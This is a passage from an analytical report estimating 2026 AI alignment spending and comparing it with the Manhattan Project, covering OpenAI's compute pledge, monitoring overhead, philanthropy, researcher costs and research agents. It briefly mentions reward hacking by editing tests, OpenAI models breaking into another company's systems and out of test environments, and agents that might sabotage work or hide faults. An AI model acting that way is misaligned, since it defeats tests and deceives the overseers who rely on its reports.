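Kahn reported in May 2024 that the team had received nothing close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised, however the promise was interpreted. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between those reviews. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

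Kahn's half-dozen sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. The sources knew what one team received, but may not have known what other safety teams were using. They agreed on the main point, though, and Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. They differed only on when the shortage began, with one source saying it went back to the team's start. So it is fairly safe to conclude that Superalignment did not get 20%.

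It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise. In summer 2024, five senators asked whether the company would honour its commitment to spend "20 percent of its computing resources" on safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They left out the 2023 cut-off, which made the pledge sound larger than it was. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the commitment in a post (NDTV, 2024).

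Kwon also claimed in the letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The 2023 announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement was about aligning superintelligence, and "safety" covers much more, which makes the commitment easier to meet. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the literal terms.

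In August 2026, OpenAI moved more computing to safety after its models broke into another company's systems during a test (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Altman told Heath that "a lot of compute" had gone to alignment research and new monitoring systems (quoted in Mowshowitz). He did not give a figure, and OpenAI did not mention the 2023 pledge in its own statement that month.

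The statement also contains a second 20% figure, which is easy to confuse with the first. OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it covers (running a model to produce output). An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" joked that this was "superalignment achieved". If OpenAI spent $2 billion a year on monitored inference, the monitoring would cost about $400 million, none of which would necessarily pay for alignment research.

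### What counts as alignment?

OpenAI treats monitoring, alignment and security as three separate safeguards. Monitoring catches bad behaviour, alignment makes it less likely, and security limits the damage a model can do. Under this division, spending on monitoring is not alignment spending. A company could reasonably record the monitoring of training runs as research and the monitoring of products in use as an operating cost. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the new monitoring system, but this does not determine what kind of cost it is.

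Security spending is just as hard to classify. OpenAI now isolates code written by its models more strictly from the internet and its other systems. This helps contain a misaligned model, but it also helps protect against ordinary hackers, and OpenAI would need some security even if all its models were perfectly aligned.

Training is the hardest cost to classify. OpenAI's alignment techniques include discouraging reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. A coding agent might edit the tests instead of fixing the program. Customers who pay for working code want to prevent this as much as safety researchers do. Training a model to follow instructions poses the same classification problem on a larger scale, and counting all of it as alignment spending would include much of ordinary product development.

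One possible test of alignment spending is whether a company interested only in profit would have paid for the work anyway. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw OpenAI's pause in training that August as plain self-interest, because models that keep breaking out of their test environments create legal and security risks. Mowshowitz agrees that incentives mattered, but still gives the company some credit. The test helps predict what companies will do without outside pressure, but it is too strict for measuring alignment spending, because a technique that makes a model safer does so whatever the company's motive.

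Some safety costs don't appear in any budget. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. An accountant could record the wages and chip rentals for those weeks, but not the larger loss from finishing the models later.

### The case for doing it in-house

OpenAI argues that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. It also wants this work closely tied to building and releasing models, because gradual release reveals problems early.

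The monitoring system shows why access matters. Its first stage inspects a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. An outside researcher who can only send the model questions and read its answers could not build that, and could not easily test a change to how a company trains its largest models.

This is a convincing reason to do some of the work inside companies, but not all of it. OpenAI concedes that companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, such as conceptual and theoretical work, which is partly why it gives grants to outsiders.

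Critics can reply that outsiders cannot check spending that a company does not disclose. The Superalignment team's shortage of computing power became public only because people close to the team spoke anonymously to a reporter, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares. Mowshowitz welcomes the August 2026 changes as more than just talk, but adds that the leading AI companies "have not earned our trust".

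Companies could disclose their alignment spending without revealing much to competitors. If OpenAI still reviews its computing budget every quarter, it presumably knows what each team receives, and it could publish alignment's share of research computing without publishing the total. An auditor would still have to check what the company counts as alignment, since moving monitoring costs into the alignment budget could produce a large reported increase without any new experiments.

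### A narrow and a broad estimate

The narrow definition used here covers pay and computing for people whose main job is alignment research. The broad definition covers all AI safety work, including evaluations, misuse prevention, monitoring and security measures aimed at AI models. Neither includes ordinary training of models to follow instructions.

The table applies the staff method to the whole industry in 2026. Most of the researchers would be at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some other developers may have almost none. For example, Mowshowitz writes that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, has no safety team.

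| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 150 | 300 | 500 |
| Cost of each, with computing ($ million) | 1.02 | 1.78 | 4.04 |
| **Narrow estimate ($ million)** | **153** | **534** | **2,020** |
| Other safety staff ($ million) | 210 | 600 | 2,250 |
| Monitoring ($ million) | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| **Broad estimate ($ million)** | **463** | **1,534** | **6,270** |

All the inputs are assumptions. The low case uses $400,000 in pay and $500,000 in computing per researcher, and the high case uses $800,000 and $3 million. The three cases use 300 other safety staff at $700,000 each, 600 at $1 million and 1,500 at $1.5 million. The monitoring row applies OpenAI's 20% to $0.5 billion, $2 billion and $10 billion of inference during the year.

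The computing method gives a rough check. In the middle case, the 300 researchers use $300 million of computing a year. If the three main developers together spend $30 billion a year on research computing, which is another guess, alignment's share is 1%. A 5% share would cost $1.5 billion before salaries, so the high case is not extreme. Altman's remark about moving "a lot of compute" suggests the true figure may be above the middle estimate.

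Narrow spending in 2026 has perhaps a three-in-four chance of falling between $150 million and $2 billion. The middle figure of about $500 million is much less certain and could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction. The range for broad spending, roughly $0.5 billion to $6 billion, is even less certain because it extrapolates from one company's monitoring costs to the whole industry.

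## What ratio results when the two are set side by side?

After adjusting for inflation, an average year of the Manhattan Project cost about eight times as much as alignment research probably will in 2026. Other defensible calculations give ratios from 0.3 to 325.

### The annual total for alignment

The total is for 2026, because the company estimate covers only that year. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

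| | Alignment, low | Alignment, middle | Alignment, high | All AI safety, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropies | 260 | 260 | 390 | 1,800 |
| Governments | 12 | 12 | 100 | 200 |
| Companies | 153 | 534 | 2,020 | 6,270 |
| **Total** | **425** | **806** | **2,510** | **8,270** |

The three alignment columns count payments during the year, to match the Manhattan figures. In the low and middle columns, alignment's share of philanthropic payments is estimated at a third, and only the company estimate differs. The high column raises the philanthropic share to half and adds half of the $200 million ceiling for governments, which is generous. The last column adds up the high estimates for all AI safety work and includes commitments in full.

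Alignment spending in 2026 is therefore probably between $0.4 billion and $2.5 billion, with a rough central estimate of $0.8 billion. Uncertainty about company spending accounts for about 90% of this range. An accurate disclosure of alignment spending by Anthropic or OpenAI would narrow it more than any further work on grant databases.

### Published totals

The entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of philanthropic funders, add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1,852 million for 2026. The philanthropy figures in this report are based on funder-by-funder estimates that total $505 million for 2025 and $1,793 million for 2026.

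Nearly all of the 2025 difference comes from Coefficient Giving. Manifund uses the $409 million in the funder's public grant lists instead of the narrower $351 million figure.

The 2026 totals are only 3% apart, partly by luck. Manifund puts Longview at $200 million, a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, instead of the $350 million used here. It makes up the difference by adding $100 million for the Astralis Foundation, which mainly funds governance and international cooperation, and by using higher figures for several smaller funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for instance, recommended about $63 million in its main 2026 round, more than twice the top of the range it had expected.

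Two forecasts make up two-thirds of Manifund's 2026 total: $1 billion for Coefficient Giving, a figure that originated with the funder, and $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which is Manifund's estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants in its AI resilience programme, but by November it had not published a list of them.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a model of future donations, starts from a much lower figure of $220 million for "strict" AI safety philanthropy in 2025. The gap is probably due to different definitions. If both figures are right, strict safety work received 39% of the money on Manifund's list, which is close to the one-third share assumed here for alignment.

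Neither source includes what AI companies spend on their own researchers, which makes up about two-thirds of the middle total. Manifund also leaves out a large company gift that it mentions in a note. In October the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, which would raise the low total by 12% if all of it went to alignment, but that seems unlikely.

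Using a single fund to represent the field would distort the ratio far more. The Alignment Project, which OpenAI described as one of the largest dedicated funding efforts for independent alignment research, is worth about $36 million. The Manhattan Project cost 177 times that in an average year.

The ratio depends heavily on the year of the funding estimate. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites a Center for Effective Altruism estimate of $9 million for all of AI safety in 2017, or about $12 million in today's prices. The Manhattan Project spent about 540 times as much in an average year. The ratio could soon be much lower. In PierreChuzeville's base case, funding for strict AI safety reaches $6.84 billion a year in 2028, slightly more than the bomb cost in an average year, though only $0.92 billion of it is estimated in the same model to be responsibly usable by the field.

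### The table of ratios

The Manhattan figures below are in early 2026 dollars. The first, second and fourth use the GDP deflator.

- Average year: $31.8 billion ÷ 5 calendar years = $6.36 billion
- Peak year, 1944: $13.9 billion
- Peak share of GDP, applied to today's economy: 0.42% of $33.0 trillion = $138 billion
- Research part alone: $2.53 billion ÷ 41 months × 12 = $0.74 billion a year

Each cell divides one of these figures by an alignment total, both in millions of dollars.

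| Manhattan measure | Low alignment total | Middle | High alignment total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average year | 6,360 ÷ 425 = **15** | 6,360 ÷ 806 = **7.9** | 6,360 ÷ 2,510 = **2.5** |
| Peak year | 13,900 ÷ 425 = **33** | 13,900 ÷ 806 = **17** | 13,900 ÷ 2,510 = **5.5** |
| Peak share of GDP | 138,000 ÷ 425 = **325** | 138,000 ÷ 806 = **171** | 138,000 ÷ 2,510 = **55** |
| Research part alone | 740 ÷ 425 = **1.7** | 740 ÷ 806 = **0.9** | 740 ÷ 2,510 = **0.3** |

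Adjusting for inflation with the CPI would raise every row except the GDP share by about 30%. Spending in the Manhattan Project's average year would then be 3.3 to 19 times alignment spending, spending in its peak year 7.2 to 42 times, and the research part 0.4 to 2.3 times.

Readers can substitute their own alignment total. With a round $1 billion, for example, the ratio is 6.4 to 8.3 for the Manhattan Project's average year, depending on the index, 14 to 18 for its peak year, 138 for its share of GDP, and 0.7 to 1.0 for its research part.

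The research row has the least certain of the Manhattan Project figures. The project's accounts are consistent with a research share of 6% to 15%, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion a year, so even the ratio in the middle cell could be above or below 1.

### Which choices matter most?

| Choice | Multiplies the ratio by |
|---|---|
| Share of GDP instead of constant dollars, for the peak year | 9.9 |
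| Whole project instead of its research part, for the average year | 8.6 |
| Low alignment total instead of high | 5.9 |
| Five-year total instead of average year | 5.0 |
| Peak year instead of average year | 2.2 |
| CPI instead of GDP deflator | 1.3 |

The choice of price index has the smallest effect on the ratio, moving the Manhattan Project's total between $28 billion and $37 billion. Comparing that total with one year of alignment grants causes a larger error. Dividing the five-year total of $31.8 billion by the middle alignment figure gives 39, which is five times too high for a comparison of annual rates.

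The two largest effects can also offset each other. Measured as a share of GDP, the research part of the Manhattan Project would be roughly $7 billion a year in today's economy, or about nine times the middle alignment total. In constant dollars, the same research is 0.9 times that total.

The result can also reverse if the comparison covers all AI safety instead of just alignment. Average annual spending on the Manhattan Project was only 0.8 times the $8.3 billion total for AI safety. But that total is a high estimate that includes unspent commitments and a very rough guess at monitoring costs, so it is weak evidence that AI safety now gets more money than the bomb did.

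### Which cell answers which question?

The GDP row is the right one for judging affordability. The Manhattan Project's 1944 share of GDP, applied to today's economy, would pay for this year's alignment research about 171 times over, using the middle total. But that peak is a demanding standard for a programme that might run for decades. The project's average share over five years, 0.20% of GDP, would be $65 billion now, or 81 times the middle total.

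The bottom row is the most relevant to whether more money would solve the problem, because that is a question about research. The 0.9 in the middle cell means that alignment researchers now have about as much to spend each year, after inflation, as the bomb's scientists did. It does not measure how much useful research either group could get from the money.

The average and peak rows compare quantities of goods and services. They would help someone plan another facility like Oak Ridge, but they do not directly answer any of the three questions.

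The table can't show whether alignment is neglected, because a field could have enough money with a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's funding, or too little with ten times as much. Comparing alignment funding with capabilities spending is a better way to answer that question.

### The comparison with AI investment

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips (capital expenditure). Fitzgerald (2026) calculated this total from company guidance in *Follow the CAPEX*.

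| Company | Expected in 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 |
| Google | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 170 |
| Meta | 135–145 |
| **Total** | **720–740** |

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. The total also looks realistic. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, including over $210 billion in the third quarter, and would need to spend roughly $205–225 billion in the last quarter to reach it.

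The next table divides the midpoint, $730 billion, by the figures for the Manhattan Project and for alignment.

| Compared with | Calculation ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, average year | 730 ÷ 6.36 | 115 |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 730 ÷ 13.9 | 53 |
| Manhattan Project, peak share of GDP | 730 ÷ 138 | 5.3 |
| Alignment, low total | 730 ÷ 0.425 | 1,718 |
| Alignment, middle total | 730 ÷ 0.806 | 906 |
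| Alignment, high total | 730 ÷ 2.51 | 291 |

At this rate, the four companies spend the equivalent of the entire Manhattan Project about every 16 days. The comparison is fairly good here because both sums went mainly into building and equipping large industrial sites.

TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) also compares AI with the Manhattan Project, putting AI investment since 2013 at nearly $1.6 trillion, 44 times the project's $36 billion. The AI total covers more than a decade, while the Manhattan Project total covers about three and a half years. The article also quotes an estimate of $650 billion for the same four companies in 2026, which was close to their January guidance but is now too low.

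The ratio of AI investment to alignment spending compares current spending within one field, and it can move in the opposite direction from the ratio of Manhattan Project spending to alignment spending. If alignment spending doubled and AI investment tripled, average annual Manhattan Project spending would fall from about eight times alignment spending to about four, which looks like progress. But AI investment would rise from about 900 times alignment spending to nearly 1,400.

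However, capital expenditure is an imperfect measure of capabilities spending, partly because some of it has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter, and warehouses presumably took much of the rest. If that proportion held all year, Amazon would spend about $77 billion of the $730 billion outside its cloud business. Many of the new data centres will also run products for customers, and alignment researchers will use some of the chips.

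The assets also last for years, whereas a year's salary buys only that year's work. Google expects its servers to be useful for six years and its data centres for seven to 40. It also has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which don't belong in a figure for 2026 spending.

The $730 billion is also too low because it leaves out researchers' pay, electricity and the data centres of every other company. Adding OpenAI's computing bill would count some chips twice, because OpenAI rents a lot of its computing from Microsoft.

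Comparing research with research gives a much smaller ratio. If alignment gets 1% of the leading developers' research computing, as guessed earlier, the ratio is 100 to 1. This comparison is closer to what people usually have in mind when they ask whether companies put enough into alignment. The ratio of 900 to 1 is mostly due to data centres costing far more than researchers.

The imbalance may be shrinking. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, notes that the four companies' capital spending has nearly tripled in two years. Over the same period, Coefficient Giving's annual commitments to AI safety have grown sixfold, from $168 million to an expected $1 billion. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, roughly 1,500 times Coefficient Giving's commitments, compared with about 730 times now. Payments to researchers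 have risen more slowly than commitments, so the real change is probably smaller.

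## How much research does the money buy?

$100 million pays for about 250 researcher-years of alignment work at a modest nonprofit's costs, or about 56 at an AI company's. A researcher-year is one person working full-time for a year. After inflation, alignment researchers now have roughly as much to spend each year as the bomb's scientists had. But equal budgets buy equal amounts of research only if people and equipment cost the same and are equally easy to find. The wartime government could get physicists, laboratories and scarce materials on terms that no alignment funder can.

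### Who worked on the bomb?

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. By Wellerstein's reading of the Army's employment chart, at most a couple of thousand of them, or less than 2%, worked at Los Alamos. Most of the others were building or running the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

The project's 610,000 hires are an even worse guide to the amount of research, because most of them replaced people who had left. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20% a month. At that rate, a site has to hire 24,000 people a year to keep 10,000 workers. Higher wages might not have kept many of the workers who left. Only 2% of those who resigned complained about pay, while 26% left because of illness and 13% because of poor working conditions.

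Counts of the scientists are much vaguer. The National Park Service writes of "hundreds of scientists and engineers", but that figure includes people who contributed to nuclear research in general. Wellerstein's chart covers contractors' employees, so it probably leaves out soldiers who worked in the laboratories. The early records also have gaps. According to Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973), staff made many arrangements orally and destroyed other data for secrecy.

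The planners badly underestimated how many people they would need. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* gives their first estimate as 30 scientists. By December 1942 they were ordering temporary housing for about 300 people, and construction crews had brought the population to 1,500 before the pupils of the site's boarding school had moved out.

### What the Army did not have to buy

The Army did not have to train its physicists, so the Manhattan Project's accounts don't include their years of study or the teaching they received. University laboratories at Berkeley, Columbia and Chicago did the early uranium research and, according to the Nuclear Museum, universities then supplied much of the manpower at Los Alamos.

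Much of the equipment also came from universities. Gosling describes scientists and their families arriving by train in 1943 with two Van de Graaff generators, another accelerator and a cyclotron, all machines for nuclear experiments. Atomic Archive calls the major pieces "borrowed". The University of California ran the laboratory under a nonprofit contract, so the Army paid no profit. The land also cost little because the government already owned about 46,700 of the 54,000 acres it wanted.

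Groves also had powers that money could not buy. In September 1942 he got authority to use the government's highest priority rating, AAA, which could put his orders ahead of those from other military programmes when materials were scarce. An alignment group short of AI chips has to outbid other customers or wait.

The war also made scientists cheaper to hire. A young physicist who turned down Los Alamos might have been drafted, and Wellerstein notes that even the laboratory's young scientists needed draft deferrals. Today the alternative for a good alignment researcher is often a job at an AI company that pays partly in shares.

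The accounts give a rough ceiling on average pay at Los Alamos:

- Running costs to the end of 1945: $36.9 million
- Average staff (assumed): 1,500
- Time since the laboratory opened in spring 1943: 2.75 years
- Running cost per worker: $36.9 million ÷ (1,500 × 2.75) = about $8,900 a year

By the GDP deflator, that is about $133,000 in early 2026 dollars. Average pay was presumably lower, since running costs also included supplies.

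Research at Los Alamos was expensive even though salaries were modest. Including buildings and equipment doubles the cost to about $266,000 per worker a year in present dollars. If a third of the staff were scientists, which is a guess, each scientist-year cost about $800,000. That is twice what a modest alignment nonprofit might spend on a researcher each year, and less than half of what an AI company might spend.

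### How many alignment researchers are there?

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. By these estimates, the technical workforce doubled in three years, although the curve McAleese fitted to the data since 2010 gives slower growth of 21% a year. At that rate, the technical workforce would now be about 730.

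Some of these people do not work on alignment. Of the 604 people in the 2025 count, 126 are at organisations that McAleese classes under evaluations, AI security or forecasting, and excluding them leaves about 480. This figure is still approximate, because the UK AI Security Institute, which McAleese puts under evaluations, had an alignment team, and some of the remaining groups mainly train new researchers.

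McAleese counts only 90 people at AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. The middle estimate of company spending assumes 300 alignment researchers in 2026. If McAleese's count is right and the number has since grown by 21%, the companies now have about 110. At $1.78 million each, they would cost $194 million instead of $534 million. That would lower the middle total for alignment from $806 million to $466 million, and average yearly spending on the Manhattan Project would be about 14 times that total instead of eight times.

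However, McAleese probably missed people. The figures are educated guesses from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and they exclude staff who work on safety only some of the time. One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members. Another noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had all risen since the 2022 version, and inferred that the current count might be 50–100% too low. Doubling the company figure to about 220 researchers would raise company spending to $388 million, within the range given earlier but below its middle. So 300 is possible, especially after a year of rapid hiring, but it now looks more likely too high than too low.

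### Researcher-years per $100 million

The company column below uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimate of company spending. The nonprofit column is based on a salary of $150,000, doubled to cover benefits, offices and support staff, plus a small computing budget.

| | Nonprofit | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Benefits and other overheads | $150,000 | $180,000 |
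| Computing | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Cost of a researcher-year** | **$400,000** | **$1,780,000** |
| **Researcher-years for $100 million** | **250** | **56** |

The nonprofit price per researcher-year may be too low for the field today. By McAleese's figures, about 390 alignment researchers worked outside companies in 2025, which becomes 470 in 2026 with 21% growth. Philanthropies and governments will pay for about $272 million of alignment research in 2026, by the middle estimate. That is about $580,000 per researcher, so $100 million would buy 172 researcher-years. If the count misses some researchers, the true cost of each is lower.

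Nonprofits' costs are also rising. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to budget more for computing and plan for higher salaries "to compete for top talent". Resolution, one of those grantees, plans to pay high salaries, though it will not match the equity that leading AI companies offer. If a nonprofit doubled its salaries and nothing else changed, a researcher-year would cost $550,000, so $100 million would buy 182 researcher-years.

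Each company researcher in the table has ten times as much computing to use as a nonprofit researcher, so the 250 nonprofit researchers would not necessarily produce more than four times as much as the 56 at a company. Theorists funded at the company rate would leave most of their computing budget unused, but a researcher comparing several ways of training a large model could spend $100,000 on the first attempt.

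Company researchers can also use models that outsiders cannot buy. In its launch announcement, Resolution warned that some of the most advanced models would not be widely available until a significant time after their development. A company may refuse to share such a model with an independent group that lacks strong security, and sometimes the decision may not be the company's alone. Resolution gives this as one reason for building a large organisation, which can spread the cost of security over many projects. The same security could take up much of a small group's budget.

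### Can the field absorb more money?

Suppose a field has 500 researchers who cost $400,000 each, or $200 million a year. Funders double the budget to $400 million, but the number of researchers grows by only 21%, to 605. Spending per researcher rises to about $660,000. If the extra money goes into salaries for the same kind of work, doubling the budget buys only about a fifth more research. Funders could instead hire people they would previously have turned down, but the additional work would probably be weaker.

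This is the argument from absorptive capacity, the amount of money a field can use well at a given time. Recent growth in funding has made this a serious concern for alignment. Coefficient Giving's annual commitments to AI safety have grown around twentyfold since 2023, while McAleese's count of technical researchers took three years to double. Some of the new money will pay for computing, and much of it will reach researchers later, but the workforce is clearly growing more slowly than the commitments.

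Funders and grantees both describe a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution says that a lack of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the bottlenecks to using more funding, and that it may make this worse by recruiting the same people. Its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, an alignment nonprofit, so their move added no researchers to the field.

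Hiring experienced people can also reduce the number of newcomers. Resolution hopes to have 40–80 staff within two years of launching and does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. If it hired 40 researchers who would each have supervised two newcomers elsewhere, the field would lose 80 training places. Resolution acknowledges the problem and is looking for ways to create positions for younger researchers.

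But many people already want to do this work. The Alignment Project chose its 60 projects from more than 800 applicants, a success rate of less than 7.5%. That rate doesn't show how many of the more than 740 rejected proposals were good. If one in ten was worth funding at the average award of £450,000, those projects, about 74 of them, would have cost another £33 million, more than the fund's total of £27 million. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep rejecting some good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

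Over time, money can also increase the supply of experienced people. Funders can pay for training programmes and attract researchers from other fields, as the Army did when it moved physicists from universities to Los Alamos. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and has set up Project Tailwind to find and fund founders.

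Coefficient Giving sees the shortage as a reason to spend early. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. This is plausible for training and new organisations, but less convincing for grants that mainly help established groups compete for the same few people, since those grants can raise salaries long before they add researchers.

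Grantmakers are another bottleneck. Coefficient Giving says its own staff's time is the main limit on its impact. It has sped up by investigating grants more briefly and requiring active sign-off from fewer people, typically just one besides the lead investigator. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, and a $10 million grant for the mathematicians' institute took 12 days. Good projects can start sooner as a result, but grantmakers have less time to spot weak ones.

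### Buying research from AI agents

AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, weaken the link between a field's budget and its number of researchers. A funder can now get some research labour by paying for computing, and a group can buy more of it within days without having to train new researchers.

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how coding agents are speeding up the company's research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35% by October. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices of task may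 explain some of the improvement.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. A research group that mostly monitors experiments would therefore gain much more from agents than one that has to write complex inference code.

In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The table shows what it would cost per year for the 600 technical safety researchers in McAleese's 2025 count to use AI at this rate, or at the heaviest users' rate of $23,000 a day, for 250 working days.

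| Use of agents | Per researcher per day | Per researcher per year | 600 researchers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI median | $2,400 | $600,000 | $360 million |
| OpenAI's heaviest users | $23,000 | $5.75 million | $3,450 million |

Even at the median rate of use, agents cost more per researcher than the whole nonprofit researcher-year in the earlier table. Including them would raise the price of a nonprofit researcher-year from $400,000 to $1 million. $100 million would then buy 100 researcher-years instead of 250, though each researcher would have far more help. At the rate of the heaviest users, 600 researchers would spend more on agents than the high estimate for all alignment spending in 2026. OpenAI probably pays less than the list price, but independent groups may have to pay close to it.

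These figures show that the field could easily spend more money without hiring anyone, but not that it would get good value. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but an agent can spend eight hours going in the wrong direction. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. This implies that six people with agents are worth at least ten without them, a gain of about 67% per person. If the same were true of 600 safety researchers, agents would add roughly the equivalent of 400 more people for $360 million, or $900,000 each. That is three times the $300,000 that the nonprofit in the table spends on pay and overheads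 for a researcher, and a little more than the $780,000 an AI company spends. Agents would then be an expensive substitute for people, but they would be available immediately, unlike experienced researchers.

The estimate depends on employees' answers to a hypothetical question, and their company sells agents, so it needs support from experiments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a small experiment in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. The gain over working without AI could be larger, because the experiment compared two models. It also covered only one well-defined task with an obvious measure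 of success.

How much agents speed up a whole project depends on how much of the work still needs people. Suppose a study takes a researcher 100 hours, with 60 spent on coding and experiments and 40 on choosing questions and interpreting results. If agents take over all 60 hours, the researcher can finish 2.5 times as many studies. If checking the agents' work takes 20 hours, that falls to 1.67 times as many. Buying more agents will not raise this figure unless they also reduce the checking or help choose the questions.

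Agents may also widen the gap between AI companies and everyone else. Mink, a writer for The Rundown AI, suggests that early access to powerful models gives the leading companies time to learn how to use them, and that large computing budgets let them apply what they learn at scale. Mink reports that the median OpenAI researcher was using just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August. If OpenAI measured use the same way in October, use had roughly quadrupled in two months, and a grant a nonprofit budgeted in the summer would already look small.

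### Can agents do alignment research?

Resolution expects most of its impact to come from successfully automating research, which means buying a lot of model output. It originally aimed to raise $100–150 million, and wants to be ready to raise at least ten times as much if it can show that many parallel lines of automated research produce results.

Its plan is to use theory to decide which automated work deserves attention. A researcher might propose a mathematical explanation of how a training method affects a model, have agents derive predictions from it, and have other agents test them on real models. An error survives only if neither the mathematics nor the experiments reveal it. Much of the work is more ordinary, such as writing better instructions for coding agents and having one company's model check the work of another's.

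Mathematics is a favourable case for this approach because a computer can check a formal proof, but checking still takes work. After OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. In alignment, a correct proof can still rest on assumptions that real AI systems do not satisfy. Resolution says the same about its own theories and plans to test even formally proved results by experiment.

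Nobody yet knows how much agents speed up alignment research. OpenAI's success rates are for AI research in general, and METR's experiment rewarded making a script faster. Capabilities research often has a score that an agent can try to raise. Alignment is harder to score, because a low rate of bad behaviour in tests may mean either that a model is aligned or that the tests are too easy. METR has also estimated that Anthropic's models improved on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, probably mostly because of AI assistance. The Rundown AI points out that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals, which includes much of alignment work.

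A misaligned agent would be a further problem, because it might do poor work on purpose or hide evidence of its own faults. But even if the agents are not scheming, Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time, because models make mistakes, and mistakes are hardest to catch in work that depends on a researcher's judgement. Resolution thinks the best human researchers are still better at this kind of work, such as choosing which theorem to prove or which experiment to run.

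## What is the comparison used to argue, and do the arguments hold?

The comparison with the Manhattan Project shows fairly well that a rich country could afford to spend much more on alignment. It is weak evidence that alignment is neglected, and weaker evidence that spending on that scale would solve the problem. Critics who think the field already has plenty of money make some of the same mistakes in arguing the opposite.

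Calls for new Manhattan Projects are older than the debate about AI. For *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein searched American books for phrases such as "a Manhattan Project for" and found that they were rare during the Cold War and spread after the Soviet Union fell. By 2013 people wanted one for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. In AI policy, the name usually refers to building more powerful AI. In February 2025, for example, US energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

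### Could the government afford it?

Samuel Hammond, an economist, called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in May 2023, first in Politico and then in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Part of his case was that the US government could easily afford a project the size of the original, which cost $24 billion in today's dollars. He called that sum "pocket change" and put it at a sixth of what the country lost to unemployment insurance fraud during the pandemic.

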